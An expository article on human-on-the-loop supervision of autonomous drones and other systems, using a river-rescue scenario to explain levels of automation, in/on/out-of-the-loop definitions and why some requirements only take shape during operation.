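# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous systems and the requirements that arise at runtime

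## A supervised drone search and the basic terms

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts without waiting for approval while a person monitors it and can intervene. In the older human-in-the-loop arrangement, the machine waits for a person's decision before it takes a given action. Designers move the person out of the loop when one person has several machines to watch or when waiting for approval would take too long. The machines are autonomous systems, which means that they choose and carry out actions based on their own sensor data and programming, without a command for each step. The person who supervises one or more of them during a mission is the operator.

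This division of labour causes problems for the engineers who have to write the system's requirements before it operates, because much of what the system must do depends on what happens during operation.

### A search on the river

Drone Response is a University of Notre Dame research system in which several small drones work together on emergency missions. Its standard example is the search for a missing person in a river. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020) describe this search step by step in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, drawing on sessions with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana. The search is a design scenario rather than a record of an actual rescue, though the group also flies its software on physical drones.

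Firefighters mark a stretch of river on a map. The drones take off and fly their search patterns, and each one runs its camera images through a vision model that recognises people. One operator follows every drone's position and current task on a screen. When a drone detects a person with a confidence above a preset threshold, it raises an alert and switches by itself from searching to tracking. The operator looks at the images and confirms the find, and the incident commander sends a boat. The operator then checks that the tracking drone has enough battery to stay, and recalls the others.

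*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes drones that recognise mist, rain or snow and respond by flying lower and slower, so that the camera can still pick out a person. The paper lists no automatic response to wind. In a worked example from *Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025), the wind reaches 22 miles per hour and the forecast is worsening. The software advises the operator to lower and slow the drones and be ready to pause or abort, but the operator has to decide whether to go on searching.

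By default, a drone whose charge falls below a set level flies back to its launch point. If it is tracking the victim, it first requests a replacement, and the other drones choose which of them takes over. The operator can overrule that choice or forbid the return altogether. A case for forbidding it came out of the Notre Dame group's discussions with the US Navy, in which a drone has found a sailor overboard and no other drone or rescue unit is near. In that situation the design switches the return off automatically, so the drone stays until its battery dies, lands on the water and floats as a beacon. An operator who wants the drone back can switch the return on again.

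A drone's sightings are often uncertain. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) considers a drone that detects a possible victim in snow with a confidence score of 0.43, which is low partly because the training images lacked snowy scenes. The designers could have the drone ask the operator, or have it start tracking whenever the score passes a fixed threshold and notify the operator afterwards. The paper proposes a third option, in which the drone first estimates how reliable its vision model is in the present conditions and acts alone only if the estimate is good enough. If asked, the operator can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more images.

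After a confirmed sighting, the next decision is whether to send a second drone with a flotation device. The first drone compares the boat's estimated arrival time with the time a delivery would take. The operator may know that the boat has been slow to leave, or may see in the video that the victim is unconscious, under branches, or sitting safely on a rock. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* that a float dropped beside the victim could get in the rescuers' way if the boat is about to arrive.

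Last, the permission to fly runs out. In one of the simulated cases that Hernandez and Cleland-Huang tested, a drone is inspecting a site near a tall building under an authorisation that expires at a set time, and the advice to the operator is to finish before then or get an extension. In the river search, the cameras and the wind sensor would not detect such a deadline, because the water and the air do not change when it passes. Someone has to contact the authority for an extension, or the operator has to bring the drones home with part of the river unsearched.

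### Requirements, constraints and what the operator needs to know

All four changes are changes in the mission state, which is the current condition of the machines, their surroundings, their task, their permissions and their operator. The operator is included because a sighting at 0.43 should be handled differently when the operator is free than when two other drones have just raised alerts.

A requirement is a statement of what must be true of the system and its effects on the world. For example, engineers can write, implement and test the requirement "A drone must return to its launch point when its charge falls below the set level" long before the mission. A constraint is a safety, ethical or legal limit on what the system or its operator may do. Engineers can turn some constraints into requirements on the machine, for instance by programming the drones to route around hospitals and stadiums.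 But an operator who orders the drones to keep searching after the permission lapses breaches a constraint just as much as a drone that keeps searching by itself.

The facts the operator needs are distinct from the rules the machine must follow. As the tracking drone's battery runs down, the operator needs to know which drone could replace it, how far off the boat is and whether the victim is holding on. These needs do lead to a rule that the screen must show those facts. But ten minutes earlier the operator needed quite different facts, and a requirement that listed everything would make the useful ones hard to find.

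The literature does not always distinguish requirements from advice to the operator. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang use "runtime requirements" for the guidance that their software generates, so a line advising the operator to reduce altitude counts as a requirement. This usage is understandable, since the guidance comes from safety standards and flight rules. But a drone that violates a requirement is faulty, whereas an operator who ignores advice may be right.

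A fallback is what the machine does when it needs a person and none responds in time. Under the rule that Cleland-Huang and colleagues gave in 2022, a drone with an unreliable sighting alerts the operator and waits for a set period. If no answer comes, the software logs the failure to respond and responsibility reverts to the drone. The rule leaves open what the drone then does. The longer journal version, *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* (Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), contains two answers. In an illustrative log of one operator's session, the drone waits, gets no reply and starts tracking the victim on its own. In the decision graph for doubtful sightings, no confirmation within the time limit means no action. The confidence score, which the session log omits, may explain the difference. The choice matters on a real river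 because tracking without confirmation can tie up a drone over a floating log, while taking no action can leave a person in the water.

Automatic responses can also go wrong when a person does respond. The same 2024 paper describes a crash of the group's own aircraft, which cruises on wings and lands on rotors. A pilot was flying it by hand when a critical low-battery alert came up, and switched to hovering to land at once. The autopilot's own low-battery rule then made the aircraft climb for the flight home. The pilot took back control but now had to descend from a far greater height, and the rotor motors failed on the way down. Cleland-Huang and colleagues think the first landing attempt would probably have succeeded if the autopilot had not overridden it. Landing at once and returning home are both sensible responses to a low battery, but nobody had decided which should take priority.

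### The cycle inside the drone

Engineers usually describe a system that adjusts itself during operation as a cycle of four phases (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge, abbreviated MAPE-K. The model goes back to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, in which the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) addressed computer installations too complex for administrators to run by hand. They proposed pairing each server or database with software that monitors it, analyses what it finds, makes a plan and carries the plan out.

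When a drone meets a bank of fog, it goes through the cycle once. In the monitoring phase, the drone collects camera images, its own position and battery level, and messages from the other drones. In the analysis phase, an onboard weather model classifies the scene as foggy, so visibility is too poor to search at the current altitude and speed. The planning phase then produces a plan to fly lower and slower. (For other events, the plan may be to switch modes, such as from searching to tracking, rather than to adjust the current mode.) In the execution phase, the flight controller lowers and slows the aircraft, and monitoring starts again with new camera images.

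The K is the knowledge base that all four phases read from and write to. It holds information such as each drone's task and permissions, and the latest weather. Much of it consists of runtime models, which are continually updated representations of the system that both software and people use during operation. Drone Response spreads these models across the drones and a ground station, so the cycle runs at two levels, within each drone and for the whole team with its operator.

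At the end of the fog example, the drone sends the operator a message explaining its change of flight. The operator knows that a storm is approaching and directs the drone to resume its original speed but stay at the lower altitude. Every phase of the cycle had worked, but the plan was still worth changing because the knowledge base did not include the storm.

The basic model has no obvious place for that intervention. Cleland-Huang and colleagues observe that the purpose of such control loops is to remove people from them, and their work largely puts the operator back into each phase. Kephart and Chess had imagined a gradual handover in which the software would at first only gather information for administrators, later suggest actions, and eventually make and carry out lower-level decisions itself. In the river search, all three happen within the same quarter of an hour. The software gathers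 video for the operator, advises on the wind and handles the fog alone, and the operator has to keep track of the software's role in each task.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Human factors researchers call keeping track "situation awareness". IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley. The definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them next.

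Suppose the screen shows one drone at 15 percent charge. An operator who notices the figure has reached the first level. At the second, the operator understands that this drone is keeping the victim in view and will soon leave. At the third, the operator predicts what will follow. If the charge lasts five minutes and the boat needs eight, the victim will be out of sight for three, unless a replacement sets off early enough to arrive before the first drone turns for home. An operator who stops at the first level may reasonably rely on the automatic return, which will bring the drone home safely but leave the victim out of sight.

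Autonomy makes the second level harder to achieve. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe this level as understanding the reasoning behind the current state, which for an autonomous machine includes why it acted as it did. A drone that drops towards the water may have detected mist or may have a failing motor, and the two look much alike on a map for the first few seconds. An operator who confuses them will also wrongly predict what the drone will do next. Drone Response has screens and alerts meant to prevent this, but operators also rely on what they see and hear themselves and on radio contact with the crew at the scene.

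### Where people supervise machines this way

The familiar example on public roads is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers with no driver on board and can receive advice from remote staff. The rescue drones of 2025 and 2026 described here are research prototypes. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) presents a ground station from which one operator supervises several cheap consumer drones where satellite navigation is unavailable. The station combines the drones' perception data into a single three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The developers had not yet tested it with real first responders.

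*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes a study in which seven participants monitored a simulated drone mission, followed its status on standard displays and responded to prompts, with and without help from an AI model. The paper calls this arrangement human-in-the-loop, although the participants' main job was to watch. *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same label to a drone that a person steers left or right with hand gestures.

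## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

One question usually shows whether a person is in, on or out of the loop: what happens if the person does nothing?

A person is in the loop for an action if the machine waits for their decision before acting. If the machine acts without waiting, an operator who could have cancelled or redirected the action is on the loop. Otherwise, the operator is out of the loop, even if they were watching closely.

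In-the-loop and on-the-loop control can look the same while the operator is paying attention. In both, the drone proposes an action, the operator agrees or refuses, and the drone follows that decision. The difference becomes clear when the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy on the radio or the data link has dropped. Only a drone under on-the-loop control then goes ahead without approval.

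### The flotation device

In their 2022 paper, Cleland-Huang and colleagues use the delivery of the flotation device to explain the difference. (The group has flown a trial delivery with a real drone, though the cargo was a defibrillator.)

With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person to dispatch it, then asks for input on particular tasks along the way. If the operator is busy with the boat crew, the float stays on the bank. With a human on the loop, the drone may start the delivery by itself, and the operator may cancel it. If the operator is too busy to cancel, the drone delivers the float, perhaps just as the boat reaches the victim.

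Whether it is safer for the drone to wait for permission or to go ahead depends on how far away the boat is. If the boat is ten minutes away, the victim may die while the drone waits, but a drone that goes ahead when the boat is only a minute away may get in the crew's way. Putting a person in the loop is the cautious choice only where waiting does little harm, although people often assume it always is.

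The paper has no out-of-the-loop version, but every delivery ends with an out-of-the-loop stage. Nobody can recall the float once the drone releases it, so an operator who was on the loop during the flight is out of the loop from then on.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues prefer human-machine teaming, in which the drone and the responders decide about the float jointly. Each side contributes its knowledge and abilities, and they weigh the options against the goals of the whole mission. The paper adapts eight conditions for teaming from earlier research. For example, people must be able to see what the machine is doing and predict what it will do next, and their trust must match its reliability. Responders also give the machine information. They might tell the vision software that the victim is wearing a red sweater, or point the route planner to a stretch of river where someone reported a sighting.

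Teaming describes how humans and machines reach a decision together, but designers must still choose a default for when one side doesn't respond. Suppose the drone proposes a delivery while the responders are hauling on a rope, and nobody replies. The team has made no joint decision, but the drone will still either go or stay. If the drone could then deliver the float by itself, as something like the paper's rule for unanswered alerts might allow, the team would become an on-the-loop arrangement whenever its human members didn't respond.

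### Where the terms come from

The idea of grading a machine's independence is older than these three phrases. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms under different degrees of automation. They also introduced a scale of levels of automation, which later researchers used well outside undersea work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The right-hand column below shows the silence test applied to this version.

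| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acts when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acts |
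| 8 and 9 | Acts, then informs the person only on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | Acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Acts |

The default changes between levels 5 and 6, which is also where Inagaki draws the line of human authority. The person keeps the final say at level 5 or below. Levels 6 and above conflict with a principle that some human factors researchers call human-centred automation, under which only the human operator may hold final authority.

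Levels 7 to 9 of the scale differ in how much the computer tells the person, but whether the person is on or out of the loop depends on what they can still do. The operator is on the loop if the drone reports the delivery as it takes off, but out of the loop if it reports only after dropping the float. In both cases the drone acts first and then informs the operator, as level 7 requires.

Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan later said he never meant the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a prime example of levels that do not suit their context. In 2000, he, Parasuraman and Wickens had proposed that designers set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Inagaki describes a US committee on air traffic control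 that took this approach, favouring high automation for gathering and analysing information but wanting human controllers to keep making most decisions.

By then, supervising automation had long been an ordinary job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that posts with very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do" had become more and more common over the previous 15 years.

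The US Air Force's 2009 flight plan for unmanned aircraft, since replaced by *RPA Vector* (2014), forecast a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The loop in that plan is a military model of decision-making in four steps (observe, orient, decide, act). The planners expected computers to shorten the cycle to millionths or billionths of a second by 2047, while people monitored the execution of certain decisions and could override the machine at any time. Those two expectations are hard to reconcile, because at that speed a person could halt a series of decisions or withdraw the machine's permission to make more of them, but could not veto a single one.

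Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that opposes fully autonomous weapons, gave the phrases sharper definitions in *Losing Humanity* (2012), and these closely fit the silence test. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon selects targets and uses force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input.

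The European Commission's expert group on AI defined the terms differently in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). "Human in the loop" means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. "Human on the loop" means that a person can intervene while engineers are designing the system and monitor it in operation. The group added "human in command", which means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, if at all.

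The two sets of definitions differ on what puts a person in the loop. Human Rights Watch requires a human command before the machine acts, while the expert group requires only that a person be able to step in. A delivery drone with a working cancel button is therefore on the loop by the 2012 definition and arguably in the loop by the 2019 one. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, agree with Human Rights Watch that an in-the-loop system takes no action without human approval. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, are closer to the expert group, using "human in the loop" for software in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person keeps the final decision and the AI only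 assists.

The definitions also differ on whether someone on the loop can stop the machine. The Air Force planners and Human Rights Watch both include an override. Hobbs and Li describe a person who receives status updates and gives guidance while the machine acts independently, but they do not mention an override. The expert group asks for monitoring during operation but places human intervention at the design stage. By that definition, a team that tested the drone thoroughly before deployment and watched its video during flight would be on the loop, even if it had no way to call the drone back.

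The definition that includes an override is more useful for an operator on a riverbank, because without the override "on the loop" also covers someone who can only watch.

### Hard cases

Suppose the drone announces that it will deliver the float in 20 seconds unless someone cancels. The operator is on the loop because the drone will deliver the float if nobody responds, even if the screen presents the announcement as a request for permission. The Notre Dame group's two designs for doubtful sightings differ in the same way. Both drones send the same alert, but one starts tracking if nobody replies, so its operator is on the loop, while the other takes no action without confirmation, so its operator is in the loop.

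A timed veto is sometimes the right design. Inagaki assigns level 6 to a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground and takes over if the pilot does not respond. Hobbs and Li report that the F-16 fleet began to receive such a system in 2014, and that it had saved 13 pilots' lives by 2023. The system manoeuvres only after a human pilot would already have done so. A pilot who has not reacted by then may be unconscious, in which case a system that waited for approval would be useless.

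Vetoes do take up the operator's attention, though. Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a simulated nuclear plant emergency in which a person or the computer has to shut off the coolant flow in a particular pipe. The timed veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, put the least mental workload on the operator. Because the operator was a computer model, designers should check for this trade-off rather than assume it exists in every control room.

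If the 20 seconds were shortened to one, the cancel button would still work, and the design documents could still describe an operator on the loop. But in practice nobody could read the message, recall where the boat is and press the button in time, so the operator would be out of the loop for that delivery. Human Rights Watch applied the same reasoning to weapons, counting a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

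A veto also has to last, because an operator whose every correction is undone within seconds has little control over the outcome. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone flying low over a sunlit river, where reflections disturb its altitude readings and trigger an emergency landing. The operator orders it to climb, but once the drone resumes control, the reflections trigger another landing, and the cycle may repeat. The paper compares this to the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, in which pilots pulled the nose up while software kept pushing it down. As a simple remedy, the paper suggests detecting the cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restores it.

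A robotaxi that sometimes asks a remote worker a question, as Waymo's do, needs more than one label. During ordinary driving the car does not wait for anyone, so if the worker cannot stop it, the worker is out of the loop for each turn and lane change. Suppose the car then meets a blocked lane and asks whether it may cross the centre line. If it stays where it is until an answer arrives, the worker is in the loop for that manoeuvre. If it may find its own way round in the meantime, the worker is giving advice that could come too late. We cannot tell which of these the designers chose just from seeing the car ask a question.

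A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, raises a different problem. Suppose the agent asks before each command and the programmer habitually presses "yes" without judging the request. By the silence test the programmer is in the loop, because the agent would stop if nobody pressed the key. Now suppose the programmer sets the software to approve everything automatically. The agent no longer waits, so the programmer is on the loop while watching and able to interrupt, and out of the loop for anything irreversible that happens while they are away. The same commands may run in both cases. The silence test detects the change of setting but not the programmer's loss of attention. That is a question of over-reliance, and answering it requires evidence about how people behave.

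Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval. Of the 21 experienced engineers they surveyed, 13 worried about subtle bugs slipping past review, yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. Hedwig scores each proposed action, then proceeds silently, proceeds and adds a line to a summary, or stops to ask. Repeated approvals make it less likely to ask about similar actions. In a test with invented histories, it stopped to ask about 6 of 11 file changes for a cautious developer and 4 of 11 for a permissive one.

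This suits a programmer who reads each request. One who presses "yes" by habit could teach the agent to stop asking, and so move from in the loop to on the loop without deciding to. Shukla and colleagues provide some protection against this. Hedwig also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, enforces fixed prohibitions regardless of past approvals, and lets developers withdraw a permission it has learned.

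### Which loop, and what does the phrase guarantee?

Arguably, the phrases have no definite meaning until someone specifies the loop. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for UK defence project teams, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, finds the target with its own radar and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the guidance to the target. Both descriptions are accurate, so people could choose whichever one suited their case for or against the missile.

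The documents above have the same problem. The Air Force planners meant a combat decision cycle, and Hobbs and Li mean a control loop that observes and acts. The European group refers to a decision cycle in one definition and a design cycle in the next. The UK card lists "over the loop", "beside the loop" and "after the loop" as further options, but more prepositions do not help much if the loop remains vague.

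Another criticism is that the phrase reassures people without guaranteeing anything. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) that policymakers have adopted an engineering term in a way that moves people further from the systems they supposedly oversee. They write that supervisors get bored, machines act too fast to be challenged, remote links add delay, and people lose the skills they would need to take over.

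Their main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that an alarm about incoming missiles was false. They say he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. They also doubt that someone in his position today would have the power to overrule the machine. As they describe his job, Petrov was in the loop in the strict sense, because he had to judge whether the data justified alerting the leadership, and no warning would have gone out unless he sent it. Yet they define a human in the loop as someone who can halt the system, which is closer to what others call on the loop. This inconsistency gives some support to the sceptic's complaint about vagueness.

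They overstate part of their case by taking the loop to be the entire system, with all its sensors, data and code, and concluding that no single person could oversee it. An operator can sensibly cancel a float delivery without understanding the drone's vision model, as long as they know the boat is a minute away. Petrov did not need to understand every component of the warning system either. The objection is much stronger when the supervisor's only evidence is the machine's own output, because the supervisor then has no independent reason to disagree with it.

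### One decision at a time

Designers could fix much of this by describing each decision separately instead of labelling whole systems. For each decision, they would state who has the authority to approve, cancel or change it, what information must reach that person and by when, and what the machine does if it receives no response.

A description of the float delivery might read as follows. The drone may start a delivery if the boat is more than five minutes away. The operator and the incident commander may each cancel it until release. The screen must show the boat's latest expected arrival and live video of the victim before the drone sets off. If nobody responds, the drone delivers the float. This takes four sentences instead of one phrase, but an engineer can test it. If the flight lasts 40 seconds and the video arrives 30 seconds late, the operator has at most 10 seconds to cancel based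 on what the video shows, and the team can see that the veto is weak before anyone relies on it.

Cheng and Cheng propose a similar scheme for software agents. It specifies when to involve a person, whom to involve, what kind of involvement is needed (approval, correction or only monitoring) and which channel to use for the request. It should have a fifth heading for what happens by default when nobody responds, because a request can reach the right manager through the right channel and still go unanswered over a weekend.

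According to the UK card, US defence strategy and policy mention a human in the loop only once, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment is more precise than a claim about a whole system because it refers to actions. However, someone still has to list the critical actions, and "informing" could cover a lot of software that filters and ranks data.

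A careful description turns a vague assurance into specific claims that a test or an accident investigator can show to be false. Leins and Kaspersen are right that such a description cannot keep an operator awake or give a junior officer the confidence to overrule a machine, and that the first choice is whether to automate the decision at all.

In these terms, the river search has people in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. The drone slows down in fog without asking, and the operator can reverse the change. The boat leaves only when the incident commander sends it. Once the drone has dropped the float, everyone is out of the loop for that action.

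The arrangement for a single decision can also change partway through. Inagaki writes that airline pilots usually handle both horizontal and vertical navigation at takeoff, may give the vertical part to the automation during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. In one mode of the Aegis naval combat system, the weapon process runs automatically but an operator must press the fire button. In its fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without waiting for the button press, because an attack may leave too little time for it. The Air Force planners of 2009 wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase.

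On the river, the operator might let the drone deliver the float by itself while the boat is still at the dock, and require approval once the boat has set out. It is not obvious that the operator should always be the one to make that switch. Inagaki reviews laboratory experiments in which people did several tasks at once and either they or the computer decided when to hand one over. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they made the choice. In others, leaving it to them worked less well when the workload changed suddenly, and tired participants were less likely to use the automation even when they should have. The engineer William Rouse gave a reason for this in 1988: a person with enough spare attention to instruct the aid could probably have done the job without it.

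If the computer may make the switch, the silence test also applies to the switch. A drone that changes from asking for approval to acting without it because the operator seems overloaded has made a decision the operator may not notice. An operator who believes the float still needs approval has no reason to object, and the drone will treat that silence as permission.

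## Why some requirements appear only during a mission

The float delivery was easy to describe in advance because its designers knew which facts would matter, such as the boat's arrival time. On a real mission other facts often turn out to matter, and the rules that engineers wrote beforehand may then give no answer, or two answers that conflict. Many researchers conclude that some requirements take their final form only during operation. Their argument runs like this:

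1. Engineers can show that a specification meets its requirements only by assuming things about the world.
2. Missions break those assumptions, in more combinations than anyone can list.
3. Some constraints limit the drone only at particular values of the mission state, such as a certain distance from a prison.
4. Someone must therefore decide, during the mission, what the requirement means now.

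The concrete content of a runtime requirement depends on the mission state, so nobody can fill it in before the flight. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, called requirements engineering at runtime "a meaningless term", and his objections are good enough to limit what can be claimed for runtime requirements.

### What a specification takes for granted

The standard account of how specifications depend on assumptions comes from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. It starts from the idea that requirements concern the world outside the machine. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements. For example, a fire chief wants the missing person found and the drones back on the bank, and cares about the software only as a means to those ends.

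R is the requirement. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do at the points where it meets the world, such as its sensors and motors. W is the set of domain assumptions, meaning whatever the engineers take to be true of the world regardless of the machine. (Other papers write E or K for W.) The engineers have succeeded if

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together.

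Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates this with a lift that has to stop at a floor. The software can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. But the engineers know that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. So they specify that the software should cut the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

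Now suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches. It stops almost four inches too high, although the software has followed its specification exactly.

Jackson requires that R follow from W and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". This standard is demanding because, as he also writes, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A new system can also change its surroundings in ways its designers failed to predict, which later makes their assumptions false.

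### A headwind on the way home

Suppose a drone has an airspeed of 12 m/s and must get home before its battery runs out. Its specification is the low-battery rule from the river search, which the engineers set to send the drone home when 300 seconds of flight remain. They assume that the drone never goes more than 3 km from its launch point and that wind never reduces its ground speed by more than 2 m/s. The longest trip home then takes 3,000 ÷ 10 = 300 seconds, so R follows from W and S with no time to spare.

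On the day, the drone is 3 km out with 600 seconds of endurance left, and the way home is into the wind.

| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to fly 3 km | Endurance left on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 m/s | 250 s | 350 s |
| 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 375 s | 225 s |
| 7 m/s | 5 m/s | 600 s | None |
| 8 m/s | 4 m/s | 750 s | 150 s short |

The drone gets home easily in calm air but cannot get home against an 8 m/s headwind. The 22 mph wind in Hernandez and Cleland-Huang's example is nearly 10 m/s, and a drone flying straight into it would need about 23 minutes for the same trip.

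A tester would find no fault in the software. If the drone stays 3 km out, it will search for another 300 seconds, turn for home as specified, cover 1,200 metres and come down 1.8 km short. S still holds, but R fails because W was false. Even if the drone turned back at once, it would come down 600 metres short, because it can cover only 2,400 metres in its remaining 600 seconds at 4 m/s. An operator who judges by the outward flight will badly underestimate the return time, because the drone had the same wind behind it on the way out and covered the 3 km in 150 seconds, a fifth of the time it now needs to return.

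Engineers can improve the specification by having the drone measure the wind and turn back when its remaining endurance falls to d ÷ (12 − w) seconds plus a reserve, where d is the distance home in metres and w is the headwind in metres per second. This rule works in any headwind below 12 m/s if the measurement is right and the wind does not strengthen on the way. The new specification still rests on assumptions, but they are easier to satisfy than the old ones.

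The formula also doesn't help once a drone is too far out to meet R. Somebody then has to choose another goal. The drone could land on a bank where a crew can collect it, or stay over the victim until the battery dies.

### More conditions than anyone can list

Wind, visibility, terrain, nearby aircraft, the data link, permissions and the operator's workload all vary. Even ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations.

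The conditions also affect one another. A drone that flies lower in mist has less clearance, so an error in its terrain map that was harmless at 40 metres may cause a crash at 10. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), from the Notre Dame group, describes how such interdependent uncertainties make it hard for a remote pilot to tell whether a small drone is still behaving within acceptable bounds. The pilot has to notice worsening performance before anything fails.

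*RELAX*, a paper on a requirements language of the same name, gives the example of an office that synchronises Alice's business contacts across her phones and computer. Engineers could add a rule for a broken device, which would receive its data through a neighbouring one, then another rule for a network outage, and so on, until they had a tree of alternative requirements. The office could still handle only the situations on that tree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Requirements-driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-adaptive Systems*, also consider it infeasible to anticipate every change when writing requirements.

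However, large numbers of combinations prove less than these papers suggest, because a well-chosen formula can handle any number of values of a condition that the engineers thought of. The return formula, for example, covers every headwind below 12 m/s without listing each one. The difficulty comes instead from conditions for which nobody wrote a variable.

Constraints that apply only in certain conditions add to the problem. A privacy rule does not restrict a drone's camera while it films only water, but it does once the drone drifts towards somebody's garden. The operator may not have thought about privacy since the briefing.

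### Three kinds of case

Researchers use "runtime requirement" for at least three different situations, and the argument is much stronger for some than for others.

In the simplest case, the rule is known beforehand but its values become available only during operation. The return formula is one example. Yang and colleagues give another, from a level crossing where a road meets a railway. Engineers set the rules for gate timing in advance, but the timing depends on the light level during operation. In light above 20 lux, the gates take 4 seconds to open or close. In darker conditions, the system may choose a closing time of more than 1 second and up to 4, and an opening time from 4 seconds to just under 7.

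*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an operator's commands. When the operator tells the drone to go left, the software treats this as a request to move at most one metre. It checks the predicted path against the terrain, the other drones' paths and the drone's own flight limits, and checks its confidence that it understood the command. If the path is unsafe, the drone shortens it until it is safe, or refuses the command if no safe version exists. The engineers wrote these checks in advance as inequalities, and the software fills in the numbers during the flight.

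In other cases two known rules conflict. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang tested RAVEN, their advisory software, on a simulated drone with 15 percent charge, five minutes of endurance, a payload to deliver and private property 10 metres away. RAVEN advised hurrying the delivery or landing safely, keeping strictly clear of the property, recording nothing there, and continuing to look for people who need help. The drone cannot follow all of this advice if the only safe landing place is on that property. In another scenario, the drone is filming 80 metres from a prison. RAVEN advises turning the camera away from the prison and searching more intensively so as not to miss a survivor, but these conflict if the survivor is lying beside the prison fence.

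Some requirements arise from situations that nobody foresaw. *RELAX* distinguishes such situations from ordinary changes in the surroundings by whether the requirements themselves have to change. Its example is a space probe whose requirements change mid-flight because scientists want to pursue an opportunity that the designers had not imagined.

Suppose the missing man in the river is conscious and terrified of the drone. Each time it comes closer to keep him in view, he swims further from the bank. The drone is following its tracking rule correctly, but doing so now puts him in danger. Its sensors work and its rules don't conflict, but the engineers included no variable for the victim's reaction to being followed. An operator watching the video could see the problem within seconds and send the drone higher.

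These kinds of requirements are not always easy to tell apart. For example, during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis faced the familiar problem of dark traffic lights, but on a scale they had not encountered before.

### Ways to handle requirements during operation

Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring in 1995, long before rescue drones, because a deployed system may stop meeting its requirements when the domain assumptions change. Their sample requirement, as Chopra reports it, is "Users should not have to wait unduly long to get a license". A monitor checks whether applicants have waited longer than a predetermined time. Chopra objects that nobody can tell whether the requirement as written has failed, and rewrites it with a limit of five days.

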